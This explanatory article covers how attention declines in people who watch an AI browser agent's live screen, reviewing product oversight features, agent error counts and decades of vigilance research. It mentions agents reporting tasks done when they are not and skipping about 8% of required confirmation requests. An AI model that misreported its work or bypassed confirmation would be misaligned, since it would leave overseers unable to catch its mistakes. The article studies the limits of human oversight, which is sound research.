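# Vigilance decrement in people watching an AI agent's live browser screen

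## What is a person watching a live agent session asked to do?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a web browser or desktop by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Some of these agents come with a live view of their browser, which lets the user watch the agent work. The user is supposed to step in when something goes wrong. Psychologists call this kind of work vigilance, which means monitoring over time for rare but important events. As the watch goes on, people often detect fewer of these events or respond to them more slowly. Researchers have studied this decline, called the vigilance decrement, since Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s.

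OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the launch post for an early browser agent, gave ordering groceries as one of the agent's everyday uses. Suppose a user hands such an agent a shopping list that includes two cartons of milk. The watcher (the person following the live view) sees the agent type "milk" into a shop's search box, scroll, pick a product, set a quantity and go on to the eggs. The agent takes sixty actions in ten minutes, and somewhere in the middle it sets the milk to twelve instead of two.

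On the screen, that error is one wrong number in a small box, and nothing distinguishes it from the correct clicks before and after it. At six actions a minute, the page changes after about ten seconds. The watcher has longer than that to act, because twelve cartons in a cart do no harm until the agent places the order, and the watcher can see the number again in the order summary.

A watcher has less chance to stop mistakes in a mailbox. If the agent puts the wrong address on an email, the watcher can stop it only between the address appearing and the agent pressing Send, which may be a single step. The agent can also strip the labels from a few hundred messages with one click, and stopping it afterwards doesn't restore them.

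Some errors never appear on the screen. Google's help page for its own browser agent, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, warns that the agent may add the wrong quantity of an item to a cart, but also that it may forget an item or report a task as done when it is not. The watcher can find a forgotten item only by comparing the cart with the list.

### The live view and its controls

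A live view may show something other than the browser's actual screen. ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, let users switch between an activity view, which listed the agent's reasoning and actions, and a desktop view. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* describes the desktop view as showing "abstracted representations" of the windows. A person following a text summary can check a detail, such as the quantity of milk, only if the summary includes it.

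The watcher usually has three controls beside the view. The first stops or pauses the agent. The second lets the watcher take over the mouse and keyboard and then hand the task back. Operator was designed to request this for logins and payment details. The third is confirmation, where the agent halts before a consequential step, such as placing an order or sending an email, and waits for approval.

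A person can confirm an action without having watched the whole session. The prompt appears when a decision is needed, so someone who has been in another room can still read the order summary and catch the mistake with the milk. To stop the agent or take over on their own initiative, the watcher has to notice the error unprompted, and the research on vigilance applies most directly to these two tasks.

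Answering an agent's confirmation requests and watching its screen cannot be fully separated, because agents do not always ask when they should. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the agent, describes a test on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the agent requested confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. In the other 8% or so, the only human check left would have been a person watching the screen.

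### Watch mode

OpenAI gave Operator a stricter setting, called watch mode, for sites where a mistake could do more harm. The system card gives email as an example, and the launch post adds financial services. The agent paused automatically when the user became inactive or navigated away from the page, and the user could resume the task on returning. An on-screen warning displayed the site's name, a notice that it handled sensitive data, and a choice between keeping the task paused and monitoring it. OpenAI presented this close supervision as a way for users to catch mistakes directly.

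Watch mode tested whether the user was present, which is easier to detect than whether they were paying attention. Software can tell whether a page is open and whether anyone has used the mouse recently, but it can't tell from this whether the person read the address line. The card does not define "inactive". If it meant no mouse or keyboard input, someone who nudged the mouse during a phone call would have counted as active, while the agent might have paused for someone who was reading every line without touching either device. Whether requiring people to be present also helps them stay attentive is an empirical question.

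Watch mode continued after OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The older text of OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* still lists a watch mode "requiring user supervision on certain sites". OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, also had a version. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent would pause on sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching.

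OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent, according to a notice at the top of its help page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced on July 9 that Atlas would be retired and would stop working on August 9. The instructions for the replacement, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, describe pauses for information, sign-in and confirmation but do not mention watch mode. OpenAI has probably dropped watch mode as a named feature, but an omission from a help page is weak evidence, and OpenAI may still run a similar check on particular sites.

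### What the products ask for in late 2026

OpenAI's agent, ChatGPT Work, now has two main browsers, which suit very different kinds of supervision. The cloud browser runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user closes the conversation or turns off their phone. In its August 25 release note, OpenAI invites users to "hand off a task and step away". Users can ask for a link to take control, and OpenAI advises them to check website addresses, screenshots and confirmation requests, and to stop the task if the agent opens the wrong site. The other browser is in the desktop app and provides a full live view. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the user and ChatGPT see the same page, and the user can follow the work as it happens.

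By OpenAI's account, the sessions have also grown longer. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) recalled that automated tasks in Atlas tended to stop after a few minutes, and reported OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT Work can stay with a project "for hours if needed". Few people will watch a browser for hours, and OpenAI does not seem to expect them to. Its launch text describes users checking the status of a longer job between meetings. In September the company added "dots", always-on agents that continue working between conversations. A dot can now also shop, and OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino-language edition of its release notes, set out the procedure on November 13. Before the dot pays, the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then authorizes the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. For the grocery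 order, this means nearly all of the human checking happens at once, at the end.

Google asks users to do more watching. Its agent, auto browse, works in a tab of the user's own Chrome browser after the user has approved a plan. Google calls monitoring the most important protection against risk, urges users to watch extra carefully where a mistake could be a problem, and holds them responsible for whatever the agent does, including unexpected purchases. The interface still makes it easy not to watch. 9to5Google (2026) reported in January that the agent's tab glows and a side panel shows each step, but the user can visit other sites in the meantime. Chrome can also run several of these tasks at once, and nobody can watch all of them closely.

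Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes that users can choose from a menu. In manual mode, the agent, Claude, seeks the user's approval as it works. In the newer version of the side panel, it does so before each action, so the watcher acts as an approver. In automatic mode, the default in that panel, Claude reviews its own actions for safety and consults the user only when needed. The third mode removes both the questions and the automatic review. When Claude handles money, messages or important files in automatic mode, the guide tells users to "stay close" and review the work, or to consider switching back to manual.

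Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* recommends the side panel for walking through a task "step by step while you watch", and also recommends notifications so that the user can do something else. Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about purchases. The permissions guide prohibits them outright, while the product page, *Claude in Chrome*, says they wait for the user.

Continuous watching is therefore mostly voluntary in late 2026. Google and Anthropic recommend close supervision for sensitive work, but none of the current help pages described here mentions a mechanism that enforces it. Software now does some of the monitoring. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September, it added a monitor that checks for cases where an agent may have misread its instructions and can pause the conversation until the user has reviewed it. Such a monitor might catch the twelve cartons,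 but it would have less evidence of a mistake if the user's request was vague about how much milk to buy.

### How often there is something to catch

The system card gives one count of errors. Before Operator's release OpenAI ran the model, with its safeguards off, on 100 prompts resembling the tasks that it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The remaining five were to some degree irreversible, or possibly severe:

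- an email that went to the wrong recipient
- two bulk removals of email labels
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food delivery order

This figure is for a model from January 2025 on a small set of prompts, so it should not be used as the error rate of any agent on sale in late 2026.

Even in 2025 the figure did not describe what users would face, because the released product asked them for confirmations. OpenAI estimated that these cut the risk from model mistakes by about 90%. That estimate seems to depend on users noticing mistakes when asked, since the 92% in the confirmation test measures how often the agent asked, not how often users caught an error.

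### The vocabulary of detection

In vigilance research, a person on watch monitors a stream of events, a few of which matter. This description fits the grocery order if each action by the agent counts as one event.

| Term | Meaning | In the grocery order |
|---|---|---|
| Critical signal | An event that the watcher should detect | The agent sets the milk to twelve |
| Event rate | The number of events per minute, critical or not | Sixty actions in ten minutes, or six a minute |
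| Signal probability | The share of events that are critical signals | One action in sixty, or 1.7% |
| Hit | The watcher reports a signal | The watcher stops the agent or corrects the quantity |
| Miss | The watcher does not report a signal | Twelve cartons go through |
| False alarm | The watcher reports a signal when there is none | The watcher stops the agent over a brand that the list allowed |

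Watching a live agent session does not fit perfectly as a vigilance task. The event rate depends on whether one counts actions, keystrokes or whole pages as events. The watcher also has to work out from the original request what counts as a critical signal, and may not have thought about brands, for example, until the agent picked one.

The 1.7% applies only to a session that contains an error, and most sessions do not. OpenAI's old count of 13 errors in 100 tasks gives a rough estimate of the rate across all sessions. If each task had taken sixty actions and each error had been a single wrong action, the watcher would have faced 13 critical signals among 6,000 events, or about 0.2%. At ten minutes a task, an error would have appeared once every 77 minutes on average, and one of the five worse errors once every 200 minutes. The step count and duration are assumptions, so only the order of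 magnitude is informative. Whatever the true values, an agent that makes half as many errors at the same pace of work leaves its watcher waiting twice as long for each one.

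## How quickly does detection fall in watch-keeping experiments?

During the Second World War, British radar crews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay spent most of their watches waiting for blips from German submarines to appear on their screens. The operators were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as a watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on the monitoring work of tank crews. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he did so in the laboratory.

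### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simpler display, a six-inch pointer that moved in a circle on a plain white surface, one equal step every second (Nir Shalev, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, 2022). Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and the person on watch had to report this double jump. The longest sessions lasted two hours.

Sources disagree on how often the double jumps came. Shalev gives 12 in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half hour. Both could be right if Mackworth fitted the 12 into 20 minutes of each half hour and left the other 10 minutes empty. At one step a second, about 0.7% of the steps would then have been double jumps. The figure of 12 every 30 seconds that also circulates online must be a mistake, because it would make 40% of the steps double jumps, far too many for a test of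 watching for rare events.

People's accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, and continued to fall more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. In one of Mackworth's variations, people worked for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them, and Shalev reports that the break restored their performance completely. Another group, who had to listen for a telephone while they watched, did worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when a call after an hour encouraged them to try harder. A third group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned them to expect more signals then, but the warning made no difference.

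People who started catching double jumps again straight after a phone call could presumably have seen the ones they had missed before it.

### The shape of the curve

Other laboratories found the same kind of decline, though its size varied. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, shows detection curves from three of them. All three presented about 30 signals an hour, always in the same place. In one laboratory, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In another, it fell from about 67% to just above 50% over two hours, and in the third, it fell from about 72% to a similar level in 80 minutes.

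Warren Teichner, a psychologist at New Mexico State University, tried to find a common curve behind such results. In *Predicting Human Performance III* (1972), he collected 37 studies from the previous two decades, limited to simple cases with one kind of visual signal in a place the observer already knew. When he plotted all the results against time on watch, he saw no clear pattern. Sorting the studies by how often signals or other events appeared didn't help much. He found a pattern only when he grouped the studies by the share of signals that people detected near the start.

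Detection fell along similar curves in most of these groups. The average drop was about 10 percentage points. Half of it came in the first 15 minutes, almost all of it by 35 minutes, and the rest within the hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a 1974 journal paper by Teichner as showing that the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. Hardly any of the studies had properly measured how well people could detect the signals before the watch began, so Teichner used the best score from the first 30 minutes as each study's starting level. A best score is partly luck, so later scores would tend to be lower even if nobody's attention had slipped. Teichner admitted that his estimates of the starting level were "undoubtedly in large error". He also drew the curves by eye and then smoothed them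 into one shape.

The 10-point average also obscures how the decline varied with people's initial detection rate. In studies where people began by catching 90% to 99% of the signals, Teichner's first curve fell toward a minimum of about 70%, though his smoothing made that drop smaller. His first plot suggested no fall in studies where people began at 30% to 39%. The studies with high starting rates are probably the closest match for the grocery order, because a user who wants two cartons of milk and looks straight at a "12" will nearly always see that it is wrong.

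Later researchers have often fitted an exponential curve to the decline, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report. On such a curve, people lose a fixed fraction of what they still have to lose in each minute, so the fall is steepest at the start and flattens out toward a floor. If detection starts at *p₀*, the floor is *p_f*, and half of the loss takes *h* minutes, then detection after *t* minutes is

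p(t) = p_f + (p₀ − p_f) × 2^(−t/h)

Teichner's averages correspond roughly to a drop of 10 points with *h* at 15 minutes. The table illustrates the formula with these values for a person who starts at 85%. Its figures do not come from an experiment.

| Minutes into the watch | Detection at that moment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% |
| 5 | 82.9% |
| 15 | 80.0% |
| 30 | 77.5% |
| 60 | 75.6% |
| 120 | 75.0% |

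A straight line would fit much worse. Someone who lost 5 points every 15 minutes would be down 40 points after two hours, four times Teichner's average loss. Several different causes could produce an exponential decline, though, so the curve doesn't explain why detection falls.

It also describes groups better than individuals. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Parasuraman and Jiang, who pointed out that individuals rarely follow their group's curve. Averaging can produce a smooth curve from very different behavior. Suppose each of 100 watchers catches 85% of signals until some moment and then drops abruptly to 75%. If half of those still at 85% drop in each 15-minute period, the group's average will match the table exactly, although nobody declined gradually.

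Individual scores are also noisy. With 12 signals in half an hour, one extra miss lowers a person's score by 8 percentage points, almost as much as the average loss. Users therefore can't tell from the group curve when their own watching becomes unreliable.

### What makes the fall steeper

The pace of events has one of the clearest effects on detection. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that when events come faster, people detect fewer signals and respond more slowly, and the decline over the watch tends to be larger. The effect remains when experimenters add signals to keep their share of events constant, so the smaller share of signals in a faster stream could be only part of the reason.

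Teichner found no consistent effect of event rate when he compared different studies. But those studies also differed in many other ways, so experiments that change only the event rate are better evidence.

The chapter gives 5 events a minute as an example of a slow rate and 30 as a faster one. The grocery agent's six actions a minute would be near the slow end, but a watcher who checks every product and price on each new page has far more events a minute to check.

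Irregular timing also makes watching harder. People can rest between events that arrive at a steady rhythm. When Mark Scerbo and colleagues made the intervals unpredictable, people had to look all the time, and detection got worse.

In a 1952 experiment on sleep deprivation, Brian Shackel's scores on Mackworth's clock didn't fall even after nights without sleep. According to Gizmodo, he had been pacing the room and counting the clock's steady clicks. When the pointer was one space ahead of his count, he pressed the button, which the test gave him 15 seconds to do. A browser agent doesn't work at a steady rhythm, because pages load at different speeds and some steps take longer than others.

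According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, stronger signals improve detection and keep it steadier through the watch. When Corcoran and colleagues raised the volume halfway through an experiment with sounds, people caught more signals from then on. Longer signals are also easier to catch, with gains up to about four seconds.

Teichner plotted results from an experiment by Baker, who used a clock hand that swept round once a second and sometimes paused. Detection held up fairly well when the pauses lasted 0.6 or 0.8 seconds, but fell steeply when they were shorter. This suggests that people are more likely to notice a wrong quantity that stays on the screen for ten seconds, even if the number is small, than a wrong email address that disappears after two seconds, when the agent presses Send.

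Teichner also noticed that the larger lasting losses came from tasks that kept the eyes busy, where people had to follow a moving pointer, check several positions in turn or cope with flashing lights. He suspected that tired eyes added to the loss of attention, although he had no direct measure of eye fatigue. Watching a browser session involves scanning and reading, so it is more like these tasks than like waiting for a lamp to light up.

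Uncertainty about when and where a signal will appear lowers detection. People do better when signals are frequent or evenly spaced. If a signal can appear in several places, they catch fewer signals and look mostly where they expect one. *Vigilance and Target Detection* presents these mainly as effects on the overall level of detection, so these findings are weaker evidence about how quickly detection falls over time.

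Someone watching an agent faces both kinds of uncertainty and has far fewer signals to detect than people in the classic experiments did. Mackworth's participants had a signal every two or three minutes on average, while the rough calculation from Operator's old error count gave one every 77 minutes.

Experiments conflict on whether a more complicated display makes the decline worse. Harry Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once and found that detection fell from the first signal. Jack Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources of signals and found little or no decline over several hours. Their participants still missed signals, but at a fairly steady rate.

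Hemmerich and colleagues describe a possible reconciliation. In one recent experiment, detection declined under low and high mental load but held steady under moderate load. A later study did not always reproduce this result, so it is a weak basis for designing a live view.

### Comparing with memory

To organize these findings, Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies classified vigilance tasks by what they demand of the watcher. One of the main distinctions in their taxonomy is whether the watcher has to remember what a normal event looks like.

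In a simultaneous discrimination, people have everything they need for the judgment in front of them. Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. In a successive discrimination, people compare each event with a standard in memory, as when flashes appear one at a time and the signal is a flash slightly brighter than usual.

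The other main distinction is between slow and fast event rates, with a common dividing line at 24 events a minute. Parasuraman found that people became worse at telling signals from other events only when the task loaded their memory and the events came quickly. In other tasks, the decline came from changes in how readily people reported a signal. Researchers still dispute how often the ability to distinguish signals declines.

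In the grocery order, a user who relies on memory of the shopping list is making successive comparisons, while one who keeps the list open beside the live view is making simultaneous ones. At six actions a minute, Parasuraman's finding would predict no loss of sensitivity over time in either case. The open list still helps, because a user who has forgotten that the order was for two cartons cannot recognize twelve as an error at any point in the session.

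Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until detection was automatic, taking almost no effort, and performance then stayed stable through the watch. Performance declined only on tasks that still took deliberate effort. Detecting agent errors seems unlikely to become automatic for most users, since a wrong quantity, a wrong address and a missing item have little in common to practice on.

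### Why the onset times differ

Published accounts differ on when the decline starts and how large it is. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, cite a fall of 15% in 30 minutes during a monotonous task. *Vigilance and Target Detection* gives a figure of 10% for Mackworth's clock and notes that very demanding tasks can produce a decline within the first few minutes.

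Some of the disagreement about how far detection falls arises because reviews do not always specify whether a drop is in percentage points or relative to the starting level. A drop from 85% to 75% is 10 percentage points, or about 12% of the starting level.

The length of the scoring period matters more. If people followed the curve in the table and an experimenter reported only their average for each half hour, the four averages over two hours would be 80.4%, 76.4%, 75.3% and 75.1%. A reader would probably conclude that the decline began after 30 minutes, even though detection fell fastest in the opening minutes.

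Accounts of Mackworth's experiment disagree on whether the large decline in detection came after the first 30 minutes (Shalev) or within them (Hemmerich and colleagues). Teichner warned that scoring detection over periods of 10 to 30 minutes tends to hide the steepest part of the decline. He first tried to use only studies that reported a score within the first five minutes, but there were too few.

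One reason researchers use long periods is that they need at least two signals in each period to calculate a detection percentage, and many more for a reliable one. If signals are rare, a five-minute period may not contain any. Hemmerich and colleagues complain that many studies still report only an average for the whole task, which doesn't show when performance fell.

Most early studies counted detected signals, but some recorded response times. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by McCormack in which people responded more and more slowly during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. If a test accepts any response within 15 seconds, as the one Shackel beat did, people can slow down considerably before their score drops. Someone watching an agent may have less than 15 seconds to respond.

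Task difficulty also affects when detection falls, as Jerison's three displays did. Some tasks have shown no decline so far. Only two of the data sets that Teichner considered usable simulated radar, the kind of work that prompted this field of research, and neither showed a decline over time. These two data sets are weak evidence against a decline in radar work, particularly because people in one of them were already detecting fewer than 40% of signals at the start.

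The onset would also be hard to measure for an agent's live view, because at the error rate in the Operator calculation, a two-hour session would contain only one or two errors, too few to plot a curve. An experimenter could plant an error every few minutes, but people detect frequent signals more easily than rare ones, so the curve would probably start higher than it does for users watching an agent that seldom goes wrong.

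## What declines over a watch, and why?

A watcher who lets the twelve cartons of milk through may not have recognized the number as wrong, may have had doubts but decided not to interrupt, or may have been thinking about something else. Each of these produces a miss, but the remedies differ. A clearer display could help someone who has trouble recognizing errors, but not someone who has stopped looking.

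### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates the ability to recognize errors from the willingness to report them. It assumes that every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Errors usually give more evidence than harmless actions, but an unfamiliar brand that the shopping list allowed can look more suspicious than a carton of the wrong size. The watcher sets a cutoff and reports any event with more evidence than that.

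Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average evidence from errors and the average evidence from harmless actions. The criterion, c, is how far the cutoff lies above or below the halfway point between those two averages. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H (the share of signals that the watcher reports) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of harmless events that the watcher reports):

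d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. If d′ is 0, the watcher reports the same percentage of harmless actions as of errors. If c is 0, the watcher favors neither reporting nor staying silent, and a positive c means that they are reluctant to report. The formulas assume that the evidence from errors and from harmless actions follows bell curves of equal width.

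Here is an invented example of someone whose detection gets worse during a watch:

| | Early in the watch | Late in the watch |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 90% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate, F | 5% | 2% |
| z(H) | 1.282 | 0.674 |
| z(F) | −1.645 | −2.054 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.93 | 2.73 |
| Criterion, c | 0.18 | 0.69 |

The hit rate has dropped by 15 percentage points, mostly because watchers have become more reluctant to report; their sensitivity has barely changed. The shift in their criterion for reporting would have lowered hits to 78% on its own, compared with 88% for the change in sensitivity alone.

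This reluctance also means fewer needless interruptions. The grocery order contains 59 harmless actions besides the error, so a false-alarm rate of 5% means about three per order, while 2% means about one.

### The dispute over sensitivity

Donald Broadbent, a British psychologist, suspected that people's sensitivity holds steady during a watch. According to *The vigilance decrement*, he attributed the decline to changes in the criterion at a symposium in 1961. Two papers in 1963 reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, but hits had not declined in their experiment, so there was no vigilance decrement to explain. Jane Mackworth and a colleague asked people to watch for brief pauses in a moving clock hand and found that sensitivity (d′) fell.

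John Swets reviewed the evidence in 1977 and found that people's criterion for reporting a signal consistently became stricter over a watch. This change often accounted for the whole loss of hits. Sensitivity fell in only some experiments, typically by about 20%.

In 1995, Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 newer studies and came to a very different conclusion. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71, which is fairly large for psychology. They argued that people do lose some of their ability to recognize signals, and in a much wider range of tasks than the fast, memory-dependent ones Parasuraman had identified.

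David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek challenged this in 2016, arguing that what looks like a loss of sensitivity can be a shift in criterion. A person who becomes more reluctant to report should produce fewer hits and fewer false alarms. But many modern vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that people make almost no false alarms even at the start. If hits then fall while false alarms can't fall much further, the calculated d′ drops even if sensitivity hasn't changed.

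Suppose a watcher's true d′ stays at 4 throughout the session while c rises from 0.7 to 1.3. Hits fall from 90% to 76%. The true false-alarm rate also falls, from 0.35% to 0.05%, but in a block of 100 harmless events the experimenter will probably count zero false alarms both times. Since z(0) is minus infinity, the experimenter has to replace the zero rate with a small number. If that number is 0.5% in both blocks, d′ appears to fall from 3.9 to 3.3, although the watcher's ability hasn't changed.

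Thomson and colleagues tested their argument with a task designed to provoke more false alarms. People watched a stream of words and responded to names of four-legged animals, such as "cougar". One group saw only everyday things, such as "phone", among the targets. For another group, ten words in every hundred were lures, which named animals without four legs, such as "canary" or "lobster". Both groups seemed to lose sensitivity when the experimenters counted every response. But when they compared only the targets with the lures, where there were enough false alarms to measure a decline, people's criterion still became stricter while their sensitivity did not fall.

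Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) objected in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* that a task with three kinds of words has more than one sensitivity to measure and may lead people to use more than one cutoff, so any single number is hard to interpret. They also noted that very low false-alarm rates distort the estimates of both the cutoff (c) and sensitivity (d′). A low rate is therefore a reason to doubt a measured loss of sensitivity, but not proof that there was none.

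Several of the same researchers repeated the word task with 130 students in a laboratory. In *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*, Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018) reproduced the 2016 result with measures corrected for low false-alarm rates, but not with the standard measures. The lures were supposed to affect only false alarms, but they also reduced the number of real targets that people caught.

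Many studies report A′, an alternative to d′ that researchers adopted because it seemed to need fewer assumptions. *The vigilance decrement* describes simulations in which A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, even though true sensitivity stayed the same. Another measure, Az, was more robust to these shifts. Some published losses of sensitivity are therefore probably artifacts of the formula, but it would be hard to say how many without the original data.

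### Lapses

The formulas for d′ and c do not account for a watcher who isn't paying attention. During an attentional lapse, a person does not process the display, so they miss even obvious errors. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2024), in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, list possible causes, including outside distractions, momentary sleep, mind wandering and losing track of the goal.

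Lapses can look like a change in both sensitivity and criterion. Suppose the watcher in the table, who starts with 90% hits and 5% false alarms, is later absent-minded for one-sixth of the time and reports nothing then. The rest of the time, they see as well as ever and are just as willing to speak up. Their hit rate falls to 75%, as before, and their false-alarm rate to 4.2%. The formulas would give a d′ of 2.41, down from 2.93, and a c of 0.53, up from 0.18, even though neither changed while the person was looking.

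Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found a way to separate lapses from the other two causes. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), 99 young adults looked at pairs of dots and reported when the gap between them was wider than a standard. The task lasted 20 minutes, according to their conference abstract, *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement* (2020). The size of the gap varied from trial to trial, so some trials were easy to judge and others were hard.

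This variation lets researchers plot how often people report a signal against how wide the gap is. The result is an S-shaped curve, and each cause of missed signals changes it differently:

- A stricter criterion moves the whole curve sideways, because people want to see a wider gap before they respond.
- Poorer sensitivity makes the curve less steep, because people confuse wide and narrow gaps more often.
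- Lapses lower the top of the curve, because people miss some gaps that nobody who was looking could miss.

If people sometimes press the button at random during a lapse, the bottom of the curve also rises.

McCarley and Yamani compared the first four minutes with the last four. Four minutes contained too few signals to fit a reliable curve for each person separately, so they used a statistical model that combined information from all 99 people. They found the criterion became stricter, sensitivity fell and lapses became more frequent.

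The criterion shift and the lapses have held up in later work, but the loss of sensitivity mostly has not. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the same method to data from 553 people on a different task. An earlier analysis of data from that task had found a highly significant loss of sensitivity, but the curves indicated lapses instead. In Gyles, McCarley and Yamani's *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (2023), an online version of the dot task gave decisive evidence for a stricter criterion and more lapses, but no strong evidence either way about sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, ran a preregistered replication and attributed most of the decrement to the same two causes.

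McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) reported the largest of the dot experiments in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*. They tried to create conditions in which sensitivity should decline, showing 356 people 40 pairs of dots a minute against flickering visual noise. The criterion became stricter and lapses increased, but they found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. They also reanalyzed an earlier study that had seemed to show such a loss, and concluded that the apparent loss came from a badly specified model.

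Most of these studies come from one group of researchers and use similar dots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent results. However, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, independently reached the same conclusion in a California laboratory with a different task.

A fall in d′ calculated only from hits and false alarms does not show that people have become worse at recognizing signals, because this measure also falls when they lapse. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* is a recent example. People who worked for 18 minutes without feedback showed a large fall in d′, about 1.09 times the standard deviation of individual changes. With feedback, the fall was 0.40 times that standard deviation.

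In studies that can separate lapses of attention from poor sensitivity, people who miss more signals late in a watch have mostly become reluctant to report them or have stopped paying attention for moments at a time. These studies should count for more than those that cannot separate the two. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that sensitivity may still decline in some tasks, which seems right.

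### Watching numbers on a screen

Most of this research used dots, tones and flashes, while a person watching an agent reads words and numbers. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley came closer to this in a 2024 experiment. They asked people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers and showed them four three-digit readings every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones 510, but they overlapped so much that people had to estimate the average of all four to tell the sets apart. One set in five was malicious.

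Among the 180 people in the analysis, the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes, and the data were compatible with no fall. Their criterion for reporting a signal did not change, and they became slightly better at estimating the averages. Lapses rose from about 5% to 7% of trials, and during lapses people became less likely to guess that there was a signal.

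This is only mildly encouraging for live views, because the session was short and signals were far more common than an agent's errors are likely to be. A rise in lapses from 5% to 7% would also matter more for someone watching an agent. People in the experiment could still score a hit during a lapse by guessing, and they guessed "malicious" more than half the time. Someone who isn't looking at an agent's screen has no reason to press Stop, so they miss any error that occurs during a lapse.

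The researchers also note that when two categories are clearly distinct, such as odd and even digits, mistakes are more likely to come from blunders or inattention than from unclear evidence. In the grocery order, two cartons and twelve are just as distinct, so a watcher who remembers the order but misses that error late in the session has more likely lapsed than lost the ability to tell the numbers apart. Reluctance to report more plausibly explains misses in doubtful cases, such as a substitute brand, where stopping the agent might be unnecessary.

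### Why reluctance grows

Changing expectations can explain the shift in criterion. People often begin an experiment expecting more signals than they will get. In the practice session for the number task, for example, half of the trials were malicious, compared with 20% in the real session. As people learn how rare signals are, they report fewer of them.

Craig, who studied inspection work, examined 30 published experiments and found that people at first responded more often than signals occurred, then brought their response rate closer to the signal rate. *The vigilance decrement* presents this adjustment as a major reason for the rise in the criterion. Fraulini and colleagues object that Craig saw it as a byproduct of poor training, which would make the explanation less general.

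A new user of an agent might adjust in the same way. Someone who has just read warnings about wrong quantities and purchases could question every odd choice at first, then relax after a few correct orders.

Expectations do not explain why people stop looking altogether. Researchers have offered four main explanations, but reviewers doubt that any one covers every case. The predictions about people watching an agent are inferences from these explanations, and none of the experiments described here tested them.

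### Depleted resources

According to the oldest of the four accounts still in wide use, watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. Helton and Russell (2015) specify that these are executive resources, which people use to hold and process information, rather than willpower in general. As these resources run down, the watcher processes the display less well.

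People rate vigilance tasks as demanding and stressful, which suggests that boredom is not the only cause of the decline. Hemmerich and colleagues cite several experiments in which harder tasks produced a steeper decline, and report that lack of sleep makes the decline worse. Fraulini and colleagues describe physical evidence from studies in which blood flow in the brain slowed during a watch, and slowed more in tasks that relied on memory.

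It isn't clear, though, that slower blood flow causes people to miss signals. If people stopped trying, their brains might need less blood, and the measurements could look the same. The theory also doesn't easily explain quick recoveries, such as the improvement after a telephone call in Mackworth's experiment, because a short call should not refill a reservoir that took an hour to drain. Another difficulty is that sensitivity didn't fall in McCarley and Gyles's fast dot task, which they had designed to be demanding.

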